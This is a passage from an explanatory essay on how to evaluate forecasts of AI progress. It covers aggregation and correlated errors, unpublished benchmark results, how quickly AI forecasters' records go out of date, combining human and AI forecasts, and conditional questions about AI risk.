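Small differences in the result can then reverse a ranking. Suppose the record on a 100-question benchmark is 96, and one forecaster predicts 97 and another 98. If the next system solves 97 questions, the first forecaster's skill score is 1 and the second's is 0. If it solves 98, their scores are 0.5 and 1.

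Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show the same convergence. In Planned Obsolescence, she estimated that her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to a score of about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. She expected a score nearer 80% because she thought progress would slow close to the maximum. Errors in the benchmark's problems could easily matter more than the 5-point difference between these estimates.

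### When a median helps

Averaging works when some forecasters are too high and others too low. If everyone's error has the same variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the variance of the average of n forecasts is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 forecasts reduces the typical error by 90%. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls by only 29%, and adding more forecasters could never bring the reduction above 30%. The formula is for means, but shared errors also limit how much medians can help.

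In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, group medians were far more accurate than typical individuals. This complicates comparisons with AI. A reader of the announcement by Bastani and colleagues objected that it compared single language models with a median of superforecasters, so only the humans benefited from aggregation.

Shared mistakes explain some of the misses in AI Digest's survey. The organisers gave everyone outdated starting values for Cybench and for company revenue, so adding respondents would not have corrected either error. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the underestimates of AI progress from 2022 to 2026 might be one large correlated failure instead of many separate ones. It also cites as an underestimate a summer 2026 forecast that AI had only a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous maths problems. If the misses have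 a common cause, a long list of them is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it appears.

Developers of automated forecasters try to reduce shared errors by combining models from different companies. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, describes an experimental system from the company Mantic that combines four models. Mantic includes its own specially trained model and Grok 4 partly because their errors differ from the others'. Mantic had not yet used this combination in live tournaments.

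Giving an AI forecaster a different persona increases disagreement without adding independent information. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when a model is asked to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress, it raises all its AI forecasts without working out what those views imply.

### Will anyone publish the score?

The answer to a question about the best published score depends partly on whether developers test their models and release the results. In principle, people have an advantage here because they can consider a company's motives. But in AI Digest's survey, expecting developers to hide strong results made some forecasters' predictions on Cybench less accurate.

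They were partly right for a while. Binksmith and colleagues reported in May 2025 that nobody had published a Cybench score for o3, although OpenAI had reported 58% on its own hacking test. But one company publishing a strong result is enough to set a record. If five developers each independently had a 40% chance of publishing one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. In practice their decisions are related, so the true chance would be lower. The winning 82% came from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up.

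Epoch AI thinks expected secrecy also explains a small part of the low forecasts for OpenAI's rating of chemical and biological risk. It can't be the main reason, because respondents expected OpenAI to report higher ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy, where it had a similar motive for secrecy. There isn't enough evidence to say whether people or trend lines handle missing results better.

### Do good forecasters stay good?

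Superforecasters stayed accurate on geopolitical questions over several years, according to a 2015 study by Mellers and others that Murphy and colleagues cite. It is less clear whether their skill carries over to AI, since they trailed experts on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament but not on METR's time horizon in spring 2026.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the weaker results in 2022 may have come from relying on base rates. Starting from base rates usually works better than reasoning from a big idea, but in AI the idea that more compute brings more capability may have been the better guide. This explanation fits the early benchmark misses, though AI Digest's more bullish respondents were no more accurate than the rest in 2025.

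No one can yet check whether individual rankings in AI Digest's survey repeat, because the 2026 questions are still open. If 20 people from the 2025 survey's top tenth take part again, about two would be expected to finish in the top tenth again by luck alone, and the chance of five or more doing so would be about 4%. Even five would not prove good judgment, because Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most of the questions were positively correlated, so people who are bullish about everything could do well in any two years of rapid progress.

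Cotra's forecasts were mostly too high for 2025 and so far look too low for 2026. A forecast that is too low can still rank well if everyone else's is lower. In Planned Obsolescence, she recalls that several people whose views she respected told her in January that her predictions were probably too bullish.

### Records that expire

An automated forecaster's record can become outdated within months. Metaculus concluded from its tournament in the second quarter of 2025 that the underlying model mattered more than the software around it. When a company replaces the model, the product is therefore a new forecaster in an important sense, even if it keeps its name.

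Since a good harness helps a bot about as much as nine months of model progress, simple bots with newer models can catch up with a custom-built bot within about a year. A bot that keeps its old model may also become less accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which language models' accuracy on yes/no questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged, and giving them recent articles only partly prevented the decline.

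People's rankings can change just as quickly. Bastani and colleagues report that the public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd on ForecastBench in a year as new models overtook it. The public's forecasts had not become worse. The superforecasters' score on the same benchmark also comes from 2024, and skilled people have better tools now. In Telling the Future, Robert de Neufville writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis.

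### What a lasting advantage would require

Showing that one method stays ahead of another would require both to answer the same questions on the same dates, over several rounds. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares political forecasts from experts, Metaculus and three AI systems. The project states that the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, while one of the AI systems, from Mantic, made its forecasts on 16 June. If Metaculus turned out to be more accurate than Mantic's system, the eight extra weeks of news could be the reason.

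Correlated outcomes are a harder problem. If m questions in a round have a correlation of ρ between the two methods' score differences, they provide about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 questions are worth fewer than five, and no number of extra questions in the same year could raise that above five. More years would help, as long as each year's surprises were different.

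A simple test is to count the years each method wins. If two methods were equally good, one of them would win all of the first five years about 6% of the time, and all of the first six about 3% of the time. If only the number of wins is counted, an annual survey would therefore need at least six years to show a lasting lead at the usual 5% level. Large, consistent margins could shorten this, but any particular language model would still be long out of date by the end. The test would have to follow a fixed procedure, such as always using the newest model with the same instructions, and the result would apply to that procedure rather than to any one model.

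### Combining people and automated forecasts

A combination can beat both of its parts if they make different mistakes. Suppose two forecasts have errors that average zero, and the second forecast's typical error is k times the first's. If r is the correlation between their errors, a simple average beats the first forecast when

k² + 2rk < 3

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts gives a smaller typical error than either forecast alone whenever the correlation between their errors, r, is below 1. If the second forecast's typical error is 1.5 times as large as the first's and r is 0.5, the average is less accurate than the first forecast alone.

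There is good evidence that AI can improve people's forecasts on general questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people in which those with an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate. But people could improve just by copying an assistant that is more accurate than they are, so this result doesn't show that they still add anything to the best current systems. Good Judgment recommends combining superforecasters with AI, while de Neufville questions how much human supervision AI systems still need.

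The evidence for averaging forecasts is weaker on AI benchmarks. For 2025, the trend line and AI Digest's respondents were both too high on SWE-bench Verified and both too low on Cybench and RE-Bench. Their average would have fallen between them, so it could not have beaten the better forecast on any of the three. Averaging would still have helped someone who didn't know which forecast to trust, because its error would have been smaller than the worse forecast's. On RE-Bench, the average would have been 0.92, which is closer to the result of 1.13 than the trend's 0.73 but much further off than the survey's 1.1.

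### Conditional questions

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts to study a disagreement among 22 people about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most.

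Conditional forecasts have to be consistent with ordinary ones. If R is the catastrophe and C is the nearer event, then

P(R) = P(C) × P(R if C) + P(not C) × P(R if not C)

Suppose someone gives C a 50% chance and would raise her estimate of R from 20% to 30% if C happened. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 10% if C doesn't happen. This tests consistency, not accuracy, but it can be applied decades before anyone knows whether R will happen.

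Conditional forecasts are slow to score because organisers can use only those whose condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, getting 100 scored forecasts takes about 500 questions. These forecasts can also mislead people who want to know about causes. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, forecasters expect a bad economy if the Democrats win an election. The Democrats may win because the economy is already bad, so the forecast doesn't show that their victory would harm it.

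The Forecasting Research Institute, which had found AI systems weak on conditional questions, is studying causal forecasts with the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, so they can check answers to "what if" questions, which they can't do with historical events. A system that does well in the game may still do badly in the real world.

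### Conditions and evidence

| Condition | Favoured method | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of about three months, with steady growth | The latest value plus any reasonable trend | Moderate |
| Forecast of about a year, with steady growth | A trend fitted to recent years | Weak: few out-of-sample checks |
| Growth has just changed pace | People who update quickly, or a short-window trend | Weak: one detailed case |
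| A major result arrives while forecasts are open | Whoever forecasts later | Strong on FrontierMath, moderate elsewhere |
| Benchmark is close to its maximum | None | Strong: follows from the scale |
| Forecasters make different mistakes | A group median | Strong in general, moderate for AI |
| Forecasters share a wrong starting value | None until someone corrects it | Moderate: Cybench and revenue |
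| Developers may not publish results | None | Weak: mainly one benchmark |
| Forecasters chosen for geopolitical skill | Experts in 2022, no clear lead since | Weak |
| Automated system uses an outdated model | A similar system with a newer model | Moderate, on general questions |
| People and AI err in different ways | A combination | Moderate in general, untested on AI indicators |
| Conditional questions | Top superforecasters over AI systems | Weak: an old test and expert opinion |
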